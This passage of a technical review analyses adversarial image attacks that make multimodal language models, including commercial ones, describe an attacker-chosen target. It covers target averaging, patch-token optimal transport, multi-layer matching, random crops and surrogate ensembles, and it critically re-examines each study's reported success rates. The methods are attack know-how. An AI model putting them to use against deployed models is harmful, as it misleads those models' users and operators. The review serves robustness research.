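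SGHA-Attack tries to reduce this by generating a pool of images $r_k$ and keeping the five closest to the text on the surrogate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{images}}=1-\sum_k w_k\cos\big(E(x_s+\delta),\,E(r_k)\big),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

Write $u$ for the altered image's embedding and $a_k$ for the embedding of image $r_k$, both scaled to length 1. The sum is then

$$\sum_k w_k\,u\cdot a_k=u\cdot m=\|m\|\cos(u,m),\qquad m=\sum_k w_k a_k.$$

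Since $\|m\|$ is fixed during the attack, matching five images is equivalent to matching their average embedding. Averaging keeps what the images have in common and partly cancels details that vary between them, such as clothes and weather, much as the components specific to each surrogate cancelled in the linear example.

Wang and colleagues also give more weight to images closer to the text, using $w_k\propto e^{\cos(E(r_k),T(t))/\tau}$. With their $\tau=5$, the result is close to a plain average, because two images whose similarities to the text differ by 0.1 receive weights in the ratio $e^{0.02}\approx1.02$.

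Adding the five images to the text target raised success to 83.2% on UniDiffuser, 83.3% on BLIP-2 and 66.1% on LLaVA. A single generated image without the text reached 72.1%, 82.8% and 61.0%. Most of the improvement over text therefore comes from using any image, and averaging five images and including the text adds another 0.5 to 11 points. On UniDiffuser, success peaked at five images and fell slightly with more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less relevant images entering the average.

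Other attacks use a real photograph as the target and need no generator. But a photograph also contains incidental details, and it may not come with a description identifying the parts that matter. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an open model describe the target photograph, then mixed the description's embedding with the photograph's. An intermediate mix transferred better than the photograph alone or a mix dominated by the text. Neither team compared a photograph with a generated picture of the same scene while keeping the rest of the attack fixed, so it is unclear which makes the better target.

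### Moving away from the source

At the start of an attack, the altered image is almost identical to the source. The baseline objective rewards similarity to the target but does not penalize similarity to the source, so the image may end up similar to both, and a victim model may still describe the source.

A contrastive loss adds the source as a negative example. Let $a$ be the altered image's similarity to the target and $b$ its similarity to the source. In its simple form, the loss is

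$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p,\qquad p=\frac{e^{a/\tau}}{e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}}.$$

If the two similarities are equal, $p$ is 0.5. With $\tau=0.2$, an image with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.3$ has $p\approx0.82$. The attacker can raise $p$ by moving the image towards the target or away from the source.

The formula looks more elaborate than its effect. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,(\nabla a-\nabla b).$$

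The factor in front is the same for every pixel, and a step that uses only the sign of the gradient discards it. Sign steps on this loss therefore move the image exactly as they would on the simpler objective $a-b$, whatever the value of $\tau$.

Li and colleagues' MPCAttack includes a further factor that changes the balance between attraction and repulsion, so $p$ and $\tau$ do affect the direction there. In one test, they shifted the balance strongly towards repulsion from the source, which evidently can make an image lose its original meaning without acquiring the chosen one. Targeted success on InternVL3-8B, an open multimodal model, fell from 91.3% to 36.9%, while untargeted success rose from 99.1% to 99.8%.

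Shifting the balance far in the other direction also lowered targeted success, from 31.7% to 14.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model. The surrogates and the number of steps stayed the same. At least part of the drop must have a cause other than the negative example, because M-Attack, which matches whole-image embeddings of randomly cropped images and has no negative example, reached 24.2% with the same types of encoder. The experiments do not show how much the source term contributes on its own.

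### Matching patch tokens

In models such as LLaVA, the language model receives patch tokens, so an attack on the whole-image embedding controls the language model's input only indirectly. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, argue that ignoring the patch tokens makes a perturbation depend too heavily on the surrogate model. Their method, FOA-Attack, keeps the cosine loss on the whole-image embedding and adds a loss on the patch tokens.

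Comparing the tokens position by position is the obvious approach, but it is stricter than necessary. If the target photograph has a dog on the left, the altered image would have to make the victim model detect a dog in exactly the same place, although a dog on the right would work just as well for the answer.

Suppose each image has only two patches, and the target has a dog on the left and grass on the right. The cost of matching two patches is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their tokens:

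| | Target's left patch (dog) | Target's right patch (grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image's left patch | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Altered image's right patch | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Matching by position gives an average cost of $(0.8+0.7)/2=0.75$, while the crossed matching gives $(0.1+0.2)/2=0.15$. The altered image already resembles grass on the left and a dog on the right, and the crossed matching strengthens that arrangement instead of reversing it.

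Optimal transport finds the cheapest matching for any number of patches. For $n$ tokens in each image and costs $C_{ij}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=\min_{\pi\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\sum_i\pi_{ij}=\frac1n.$$

The number $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of patch $i$ matched to patch $j$. The two conditions require the plan to use every patch in full, so the attack cannot match everything to the easiest part of the target.

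Averaging all the patch tokens would also ignore position, but it loses more information than optimal transport. Let the target's tokens be $(1,0)$ for the dog and $(0,1)$ for the grass, and let both tokens of the altered image be $(0.71,0.71)$. The two averages point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, even though both altered tokens are the same blend of dog and grass and match neither target token. Optimal transport compares tokens in pairs, so it gives a loss of 0.29.

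Real encoders produce many patch tokens, and many of these are nearly redundant. FOA-Attack groups them into three or five clusters and matches the cluster averages. It uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which quickly finds an approximate matching that spreads a little weight over other pairs. In the two-patch example, this matching still puts more than 99% of the weight on the crossed pairs.

Jia and colleagues report that, on 1,000 images and with the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack, targeted success rose from 60.3% to 75.1% on GPT-4o, from 44.8% to 53.4% on Gemini-2.0 and from 6.0% to 11.9% on Claude-3.5. The method behind these gains also reweights the surrogates during the attack and makes a second attempt with more clusters when the first fails. A test on 100 images measures the effect of the additional attempts.

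| Attack | Total time | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 90 min | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 clusters | 113 min | 76% | 12% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 then 5 clusters | 217 min | 81% | 16% |
| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, 8 then 10 clusters | 410 min | 84% | 18% |

A single run of FOA-Attack misled GPT-4o on only three more images than M-Attack did, and Claude-3.5 on two more. With 100 images, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about four points, so these differences could be due to chance. FOA-Attack needed at least one more run to achieve its larger gains. M-Attack was not rerun in this test, but it uses random crops, so it might also succeed on a second try. If the attacker uses the victim model's answer to judge whether an attempt failed, retrying also provides feedback that a pure transfer attack would not have.

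Removing the patch loss from the full method reduced success from 81% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 12% on Claude-3.5. These drops may not reflect the loss of patch matching alone, because without the patch loss there are no clusters to increase, and the reduced version may therefore have lost its second attempt too. FOA-Attack reached the same 76% on GPT-4o in a single run.

Li and colleagues retested M-Attack and FOA-Attack with the same kinds of surrogate and the same budget. Across GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5, M-Attack averaged 36.8%, almost the same as the 37.0% in the earlier paper. FOA-Attack averaged 40.5%, down from 46.8%, so its advantage shrank from 9.8 points to 3.8. Patch matching probably helps, but the loss alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 15 points on GPT-4o.

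### Matching several layers

An image encoder processes the patches in a series of layers, and most attacks use only the result of the last one. Two encoders may reach similar intermediate results and then differ in how they combine them. SGHA-Attack therefore matches the target at three layers $l$ spread over the second half of the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layers}}=\sum_l\Big[\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(g_l,\hat g_l)\big)+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(\bar z_l,\hat z_l)\big)\Big].$$

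Here $g_l$ is the whole-image token at layer $l$ and $\bar z_l$ is the average of the patch tokens. The vectors with hats are the same quantities averaged over the five generated images, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each part. Averaging the patch tokens means objects don't need to be in the same place, but it allows the kind of blending that optimal transport would detect.

A third loss compares the image token at each of these layers with the text token at the corresponding depth of CLIP's text encoder. To make the tokens comparable, it applies the projections that CLIP uses after its last layers. CLIP's training does not guarantee that these projections are meaningful at earlier layers.

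Wang and colleagues added the losses one at a time, which makes their ablation unusually informative. The figures are targeted success rates.

| What the objective matches | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, last layer | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Text, plus five images at the last layer | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Text, plus five images at three layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
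| Text, plus five images at both | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| As above, plus text at three layers | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The second and third rows use the same text and generated images, and differ mainly in which layers the attack uses to match the images. Matching at three layers instead of the last one raised success on LLaVA by 27 points. The layer loss also adds patch tokens, so depth may not explain the whole gain. Even so, this is better evidence that changing the features helps than a comparison between two complete methods would be. It also agrees with the gain from late image layers in O-Attack.

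The addition in the final row had no effect distinguishable from chance. Success rates changed by 0.6, −1.0 and 0.2 points, and a rate near 95% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Matching the text at intermediate layers helped when it was the only addition to the baseline, but so did every other loss that Wang and colleagues tried.

The high rates in this table may overstate how well the attacks transfer. UniDiffuser, BLIP-2 and LLaVA use image encoders of three different sizes, and Wang and colleagues chose layers for surrogates of the same three sizes. If they attacked each model using a surrogate similar to its own encoder, the test was easier than transfer to an unknown model. Results on closed models suggest that this difference matters a great deal. The attack that matches one generated image succeeded on 61.0% of images with LLaVA, but on none of 100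 with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 or Claude-3.5, even with three CLIP surrogates and twice the budget.

At a budget of 16/255, adding SGHA-Attack to M-Attack raised targeted success from 47% to 79% on GPT-4o, from 45% to 67% on Gemini-2.0, and from 7% to 26% on Claude-3.5. Both attacks used three CLIP surrogates and 300 steps, so additional surrogates did not cause the gains. However, the tests on these commercial models do not separate the effect of the generated images from that of the layers. The extra losses also add computation. On open models, SGHA-Attack took 6.6 seconds per image, more than twice as long as matching one generated image.

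### Image regions tied to the text

All the losses so far treat the image as a whole or summarise its patches. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examine which patches are most worth perturbing. Their attack is untargeted, so it only has to remove the evidence for a correct description.

Researchers marked the 20% of image patches that mattered most to CLIP and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.112. Two random sets of this size would give about $0.04/0.36=0.111$, so the patches important to CLIP overlapped with those important to LLaVA no more than expected by chance, even though LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP.

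A map that takes the caption into account did better. It comes from Grad-ECLIP, a method for explaining CLIP's decisions. An image-captioning model first describes the picture, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture and the description. Each patch $i$ then receives the score

$$s_i=\alpha_i\,\big(v_i\cdot\nabla_o\cos\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the patch's value vector (the content that the last attention layer takes from it), $\alpha_i$ is the attention the patch receives, and the gradient says how the similarity responds to the layer's output $o$. A high score means that the patch helps CLIP to connect the picture with the words. The overlap with LLaVA's important patches rose to 0.223, which means the two sets shared about 36% of their patches instead of the 20% expected by chance. That is an improvement, but most of the patches still differed.

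Zhang and colleagues also hid patches and measured how many key words remained in the victim's caption. Hiding high-scoring patches removed more key words than hiding the same number of random patches. This test is better evidence for the map than the overlap is, because it directly measures the effect on the caption.

The attack pushes the whole image away from its caption and from its original tokens. It also takes each noun phrase in the caption, such as "a brown dog", and finds the set $R_n$ of patches that the map connects with it. A local loss, which the attacker maximises, pushes those patches away from the phrase's original average token $c_n$:

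$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_n|}\sum_{i\in R_n}\big[1-\cos(z_i(x_s+\delta),c_n)\big].$$

The loss counts every patch in $R_n$, so altering only the dog's head is not enough. Zhang and colleagues had noticed this kind of partial damage in VT-Attack, an earlier method that targets visual tokens.

In image captioning, the untargeted success rate on LLaVA rose from 46.0% with VT-Attack to 55.4%, and the rate on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 31.4% to 39.0%. When every method used three CLIP surrogates and transformed inputs, the rate rose from 64.3% to 80.0% on GPT-4o and from 63.7% to 81.7% on GPT-5.4.

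But the attack also had a larger budget in the regions that match the text. Its formula limits the average change to 8/255, whereas a budget usually limits the change to each pixel value. One fifth of the total allowance is spread evenly over the image and the rest goes to the matching regions. If those regions cover a quarter of the image and have equal scores, a pixel value there may change by $1.6+4\times6.4=27.2$ out of 255, more than three times the 8/255 limit for the other attacks.

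These results therefore cannot show that the regions are better features to attack. A useful control would give the other attacks the same average budget to distribute over the same regions, or limit all methods to 8/255 everywhere. The regions might still prove to be better targets under such a test, since the masking experiment does not depend on the budget, but the main reported gains would probably be smaller.

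### Encoders trained in different ways

CLIP's training encourages it to represent what people write about in captions. MPCAttack adds two encoders with different training: the one from InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model trained to answer questions about images, and DINOv2, which learns from images without text. Li and colleagues argue that each kind of training captures only part of an image's meaning, so a perturbation that works on all three encoders should depend less on any one of them.

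MPCAttack scales each kind of embedding to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. Li and colleagues say that optimising this vector balances the encoders adaptively. Their formula does not do this. Each of the three parts has length 1, so the joined vector has length $\sqrt3$, and

$$\cos(z_{\text{adv}},z_t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt3\sqrt3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(z^{(j)}_{\text{adv}},z^{(j)}_t\big).$$

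This is the plain average of three cosine similarities, as in an ordinary ensemble. The contrastive loss uses this average for the target and the corresponding average for the source, so it also gives each kind of encoder a fixed weight of one third.

Any benefit must then come from the encoders themselves or from the other changes in the method. Li and colleagues also added the new encoders to M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which is a good way to separate the two effects. The table gives targeted attack success on four open victim models.

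| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| M-Attack with added encoders | 24.2% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 33.0% | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| FOA-Attack with added encoders | 32.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 42.4% | 58.1% |
| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 63.3% |

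The complete method beats the original FOA-Attack by 14.7 points on average. Adding the encoders to FOA-Attack closes 9.5 points of that gap, or nearly two thirds. The remaining 5.3 points come from the contrastive loss, the generated descriptions and momentum in the steps combined, and their individual effects can't be separated.

Most of the remaining difference also comes from one victim model, GLM-4.1V-9B. On Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, the two methods perform almost equally once they use the same kinds of encoder. Small differences deserve little weight because Li and colleagues report the same MPCAttack settings in two separate experiments, and the success rates differ by up to 4.7 points.

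FOA-Attack still beats M-Attack by an average of 6.5 points when both use the added encoders. This is some independent support for matching patch tokens, though the earlier doubt about second attempts applies here too.

The experiment separates the effect of the encoders from that of the loss, but it does not separate the effect of using differently trained encoders from that of using more of them. M-Attack normally uses three CLIP encoders, and the extended version adds InternVL3-1B and DINOv2. A control that added two more versions of CLIP instead would show whether the different training matters or whether any two extra surrogates would work as well. The linear example suggests that different kinds of encoders should help more, but it cannot establish this for real models.

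InternVL3-8B is also a questionable test of transfer, since the attack uses a smaller model from the same family. The gain on LLaVA is more informative because neither added encoder comes from LLaVA's family.

CLIP remained the most important part. Removing it reduced success more than removing InternVL3-1B or DINOv2 did, and replacing it with SigLIP 2, another encoder trained on images and text, also reduced transfer. Li and colleagues attribute CLIP's importance to its resemblance to the image encoders inside multimodal models. If they are right, the best surrogate is the one most similar to the encoders developers use, and the ranking could change when developers adopt others.

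On commercial models, MPCAttack raised targeted success over FOA-Attack from 69.3% to 88.0% on GPT-5 and from 50.4% to 78.9% on Gemini-2.0, but success on Claude-3.5 hardly changed (7.3% and 8.2%). Li and colleagues did not test the older attacks with added encoders on these models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement is due to the encoders. SGHA-Attack's losses had a larger effect on Claude-3.5, raising success from 7% to 26% with CLIP surrogates alone, though that test used only 100 images and had different targets.

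## Random crops and other changes of view

The losses compared so far differ in which vectors they match. An attacker can also change what the encoder receives by cropping, shifting or resizing the altered image in a new way at every step. M-Attack, which several of the methods above extend, does this.

### Scoring the average view

A view is one randomly transformed copy of an image. The baseline objective scores a single view, the whole image in its usual position. The alternative is to score the average over many views:

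$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(T(x_s+\delta)),\,E_i(x_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $T$ is a random transformation, such as a crop enlarged to full size, and $\mathcal{D}$ sets how likely each transformation is. The perturbation is the same in every view.

Suppose there are twenty equally likely crop positions. One pattern raises the similarity to the target by 0.6 in a single position and has no effect in the other nineteen, so its average gain is 0.03. Another raises the similarity by 0.2 in every position, so its average gain is 0.2. An attacker who tests only the first pattern's best position would choose that pattern, even though the second has the higher average gain.

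Most surrogates in this literature are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into a fixed grid of patches, often 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. A victim may resize the image or use a different patch size, so its grid lines fall elsewhere. A pattern that depends on the surrogate's grid probably won't work on such a victim, and optimising over random views penalises these patterns. Random views don't account for differences in training data, so they address only part of the overfitting to the surrogate.

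The attacker draws one or more transformations at each step and uses their gradients to estimate the gradient of the average. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

### Earlier transformations

Input diversity, a method from 2018, randomly resizes the image and pads it with a border before some of the attack's steps. Translation-invariant attacks, from 2019, optimize the average loss over shifted copies of the image. To save computation, they compute one gradient and blur it, on the assumption that a shifted image has nearly the same gradient as the original. This assumption is reasonable for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. Most image classifiers were convolutional networks when both methods were introduced.

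*Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) applied the idea to models trained on image-text pairs, using several captions and several scales of each image instead of a single pair. *MAA* (2025) slides a window across the image at several scales, moving it by a random distance smaller than one patch so that the same content falls differently on the encoder's patch grid each time. The rationale is that an encoder's fixed patch size ties a perturbation to regions and features that matter only to that encoder.

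### M-Attack

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts by examining earlier attacks that had failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image, and their values followed a nearly uniform distribution. The target models often described these images vaguely, as "blurry" or "abstract" for example. The paper puts the share of vague answers at around 20%, but it ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini-2.0. The researchers concluded that the models had detected something odd but could not recognise it, because the perturbations lacked semantic detail.

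The distribution of values is weak evidence for this, because shuffling the pixels of a picture of a dog leaves the distribution unchanged but makes the dog unrecognizable. The vague answers are more informative, though they also fit several explanations.

M-Attack addresses this by making parts of the image resemble the target on their own. At every step it cuts a random rectangle from the altered image, covering at least half the area, and enlarges it to full size. It then moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target image, or of a random crop from the target. Any two rectangles that each cover more than half the image must overlap, so successive steps work on many of the same pixels while bringing in new ones.

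This procedure changes pixels near the centre of the image more often than those near the edges, because pixels outside the crop receive no gradient. A square crop with half the image's area has sides 71% as long as the image's, so it always contains the centre. A point one tenth of the way in from both the left and the top edge falls inside only 12% of such crops. Li and colleagues show that the perturbation builds up in the middle and present this as a focus on regions rich in meaning, but the geometry would produce much of the same concentration whatever the centre contained.

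To measure success, they had the same commercial model describe the altered and target images, then had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. This test is lenient, because any rating above 0.3 counted as a success and the language model's instructions describe ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". A stricter test counts how many keywords that people wrote for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", appear in the victim's description. The results below are for 100 images with a budget of 16/255.

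| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude-3.5 | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude-3.7 | 37% | 16% | 3% |

AnyAttack, which relies on large-scale pre-training, was the best earlier method in the comparison. By the lenient test, it reached 42% on GPT-4o, 48% on Gemini-2.0 and 23% on Claude-3.5. Matching whole images on a single encoder never exceeded 2%.

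The improvement was large, but the "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the OpenAI models and the lenient test. On 1,000 images, 86.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o passed the 0.3 threshold, 39.9% passed 0.6 and 5.6% passed 0.9. On Claude-3.5, AnyAttack did slightly better than M-Attack at the lowest threshold, with 21.1% against 19.4%. Other teams later measured lower rates for M-Attack.

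In the ablations, most attacks failed without crops of the source image, while removing the crops of the target made little difference. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, the same reversal as in the linear example. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. With crops covering 50% to 90% of the image, attacks succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and 22% against Claude-3.5. With crops covering 10% to 40%, the rates were 57% and zero.

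These experiments strongly support varying position and scale, but they do not establish that semantic detail is why it helps. Random crops would also help if they merely removed patterns that depend on the surrogate's grid, and the ablations cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue from optimal transport that matching pieces of two images can have a lower transport cost than matching the whole images. However, M-Attack pairs its crops at random and does not search for the matching with the lowest cost.

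### Neighbouring crops, unrelated gradients

A year later, largely the same team studied M-Attack again in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). They found that its gradients at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of almost zero, meaning that each step pushed the image in a direction nearly unrelated to the last.

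They then kept the image fixed and compared the gradients of random pairs of crops. The similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the area the two crops covered together. For example, two crops of equal height, each 180 pixels wide and offset sideways by 20 pixels, share a strip 160 pixels wide and together cover a width of 200, which is exactly 80%. Each crop shares eight ninths of its area with the other, yet their gradients have little in common.

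Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the patch grid. A shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and the attention layers spread the effect through the network. ViT gradients are also concentrated in sharp spikes, so even similar patterns stop matching when slightly misaligned. In their comparison, the gradient of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept its pattern under the same shifts. The shortcut behind translation-invariant attacks therefore has little justification when the surrogates are ViTs.

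A source crop determines which part of the perturbation a step can adjust. Cropping the target adds further variation by changing the target embedding for that step. M-Attack switches between the whole target and a strongly cropped version.

Why does M-Attack work at all if its steps barely agree? Write the gradient from crop $k$ as $g_k=\mu+n_k$, where $\mu$ is the average over all crops and $n_k$ is noise with mean zero and mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The noise from two independent crops cancels on average in their dot product, so their typical cosine similarity is about

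$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to noise three times as long as the signal. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even a small positive value such as 0.1 indicates some agreement. Over hundreds of steps, the signal accumulates while much of the noise cancels.

### What ten crops buy

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of $K$ random crops at each step. If the crops are independent, averaging reduces the variance of the noise from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/K$, and its standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt K$. Ten crops reduce the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32%, of its single-crop value, but require ten times as many source gradients. Reducing it to 10% would take a hundred crops.

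Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between successive gradients rose from almost zero to around 0.2. This is close to what averaging alone would give. With ten crops, a cosine of 0.2 requires

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2/10}=0.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2=40\,\|\mu\|^2.$$

The cosine between two single-crop gradients would then be $1/41$, or about 0.024, which fits the description "almost zero". The new method changes other things too, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. If the estimate is right, the noise is still twice as long as the signal after averaging ten crops. For a pixel value with the same noise-to-signal ratio as the whole gradient and normally distributed noise, one crop gives the correct sign 56% of the time and ten crops give it 69%.

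Ten steps with one crop each would also average out some of the noise, and they need as many source gradients as one step with ten crops. A fair test of multiple crops should therefore hold the computation fixed. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, on all six commercial models tested. But 100 steps with ten crops require 1,000 crop gradients per surrogate, twice as many as 500 steps with one, so this comparison doesn't show whether multiple crops are better for the same computation.

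The $\sqrt K$ rule also assumes that the crops make unrelated errors. Two crops that nearly coincide contain almost the same pixels in almost the same patches, so the second gradient mostly repeats the first, noise included. Zhao and colleagues account for this with the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\Big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the noise of two crops. If $\bar\rho$ were 0.1 and the bound were tight, ten crops would leave 44% of the standard deviation instead of 32%, and even an unlimited number would leave 32%. Ten crops clustered in one part of the image would therefore gain less than ten spread over all of it.

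If the crops are drawn independently, the variance is $\sigma^2/K$. Whatever the crops have in common on average already belongs to $\mu$, and pairs that overlap heavily are offset by pairs that overlap less than usual, so the cross terms average to exactly zero. The team argues that the correlation cannot be zero because all the crops come from one image, which is too pessimistic for independent crops. Overlap does raise the variance when the attacker draws the crops close together, as with a window that moves only a few pixels at a time.

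A more important limit is that $\mu$ is the surrogates' average gradient, not the victim's. Adding crops cannot remove quirks of the surrogates that persist across crops. In the published tests, going from five crops to forty should have reduced the noise by a factor of 2.8, but success rose only from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Success on GPT-6 Luna showed no consistent trend, and on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash it was above 90% at every setting.

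### Steadier targets and remembered gradients

M-Attack-V2 also replaces the strong crops of the target. It retrieves a few auxiliary images whose embeddings are close to the target's from a large photo collection, and applies only mild changes to them and to the target. With $\ell$ for the loss between two embeddings, the total loss on one surrogate is

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\ell\big(E(T_k(x_s+\delta)),y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\ell\big(E(T_k(x_s+\delta)),y_p\big)\Big].$$

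Here $y_0$ is the target's embedding, $y_1,\dots,y_P$ are the auxiliary images' embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the auxiliary images. With a cosine loss, this amounts to matching one weighted average of these embeddings, as with the generated images in SGHA-Attack.

The theoretical case for this change is weak. Zhao and colleagues show that strongly transforming the target moves its embedding by at most $L\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average change in the pixels and $L$ limits how fast the encoder's output can change. For an auxiliary image with a mild transformation, the limit is $L\tilde\alpha+d$, where $\tilde\alpha$ is much smaller than $\alpha$ and $d$ bounds the average distance between the auxiliary embeddings and the target's. The second limit is lower only if $d$ is small enough, and even then the actual movement could be larger, so experiments are needed to compare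 the two.

The method's form of momentum keeps a running average of the gradients,

$$m_i=\beta\,m_{i-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i,$$

in which a gradient from $j$ steps ago still counts for $\beta^j$ times as much as the newest. With $\beta=0.9$, that is 35% after ten steps. Ordinary momentum does the same, but random crops give it an additional role. A corner pixel that seldom falls inside a crop keeps moving for a while after the crop has gone elsewhere. The team calls this Patch Momentum, and combines it with a rule that scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradients, so that a few spikes don't dominate.

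This running average needs no extra gradients, and if the noise were independent from step to step, its variance would be $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)=1/19$ of a single gradient's. But the older gradients are partly out of date, because the image has changed since they were computed.

### How much the changes help

The largest comparison gives targeted success rates for 1,000 pairs of source and target images, with a budget of 16/255, the same lenient threshold of 0.3 and a newer judge.

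| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 78% | 88% |

M-Attack-V2 outperformed M-Attack by at least 25 points on each of the three GPT-6 models, too large a gain to be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. On the stricter test, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers with all the keywords also rose, from 7% to 18%. However, M-Attack-V2 uses four CLIP encoders and M-Attack used three, so part of the gain may come from the change in surrogates.

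An ablation on 100 pairs keeps the four encoders and removes the other changes.

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One crop per step, no auxiliary images | 32% | 49% |
| No Patch Momentum | 46% | 70% |

Most of these differences are hard to interpret because results vary widely between experiments. With the same reported settings, the full method scored 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna in three experiments, and 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra. Using one crop lowered success on GPT-6 Luna by less than this spread. Removing both the additional crops and the auxiliary images lowered success by 26 and 19 points, which exceeds the spread on both models. The additional crops and auxiliary images therefore probably help when combined, but how much each contributes is uncertain. The effect of momentum is even less clear,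 since removing it slightly raised success on GPT-6 Astra.

Running M-Attack-V2 with the five surrogates that MPCAttack uses gives better evidence. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 48% for MPCAttack. Its success rate was also higher on GPT-6.1 Sol (62% compared with 38%) and GPT-6 Luna (81% compared with 49%). Because the surrogates are identical, the difference must come from the rest of the method, which includes a different loss. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, which is too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

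## Using several surrogates and penalising their disagreement

Most of the attacks described use three to five surrogates and weight them equally. In the linear example, averaging over surrogates helped because their private components partly cancelled. But a high average score can hide a surrogate on which the attack fails, and the attack will probably also fail on a victim that resembles this surrogate. Researchers have therefore tried weighting the surrogates unequally, choosing among them, and penalising differences between their scores.

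### Outputs, losses or gradients

An attacker can combine surrogates by averaging their outputs, their losses or their gradients, and the choice affects which surrogate has the most influence. Suppose two classifiers give the target label probabilities $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.01$. The attacker can average the probabilities and compute one loss, or compute a loss for each classifier and average the two:

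$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outputs}}=-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{losses}}=-\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2}{2}.$$

A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. When the target label's logit rises slightly, its probability $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The loss gradient with respect to classifier $i$'s target logit therefore has magnitude $p_i(1-p_i)/(p_1+p_2)$ with averaged outputs and $(1-p_i)/2$ with averaged losses.

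| | Pull on the classifier at 0.9 | Pull on the classifier at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged outputs | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Averaged losses | 0.050 | 0.495 |

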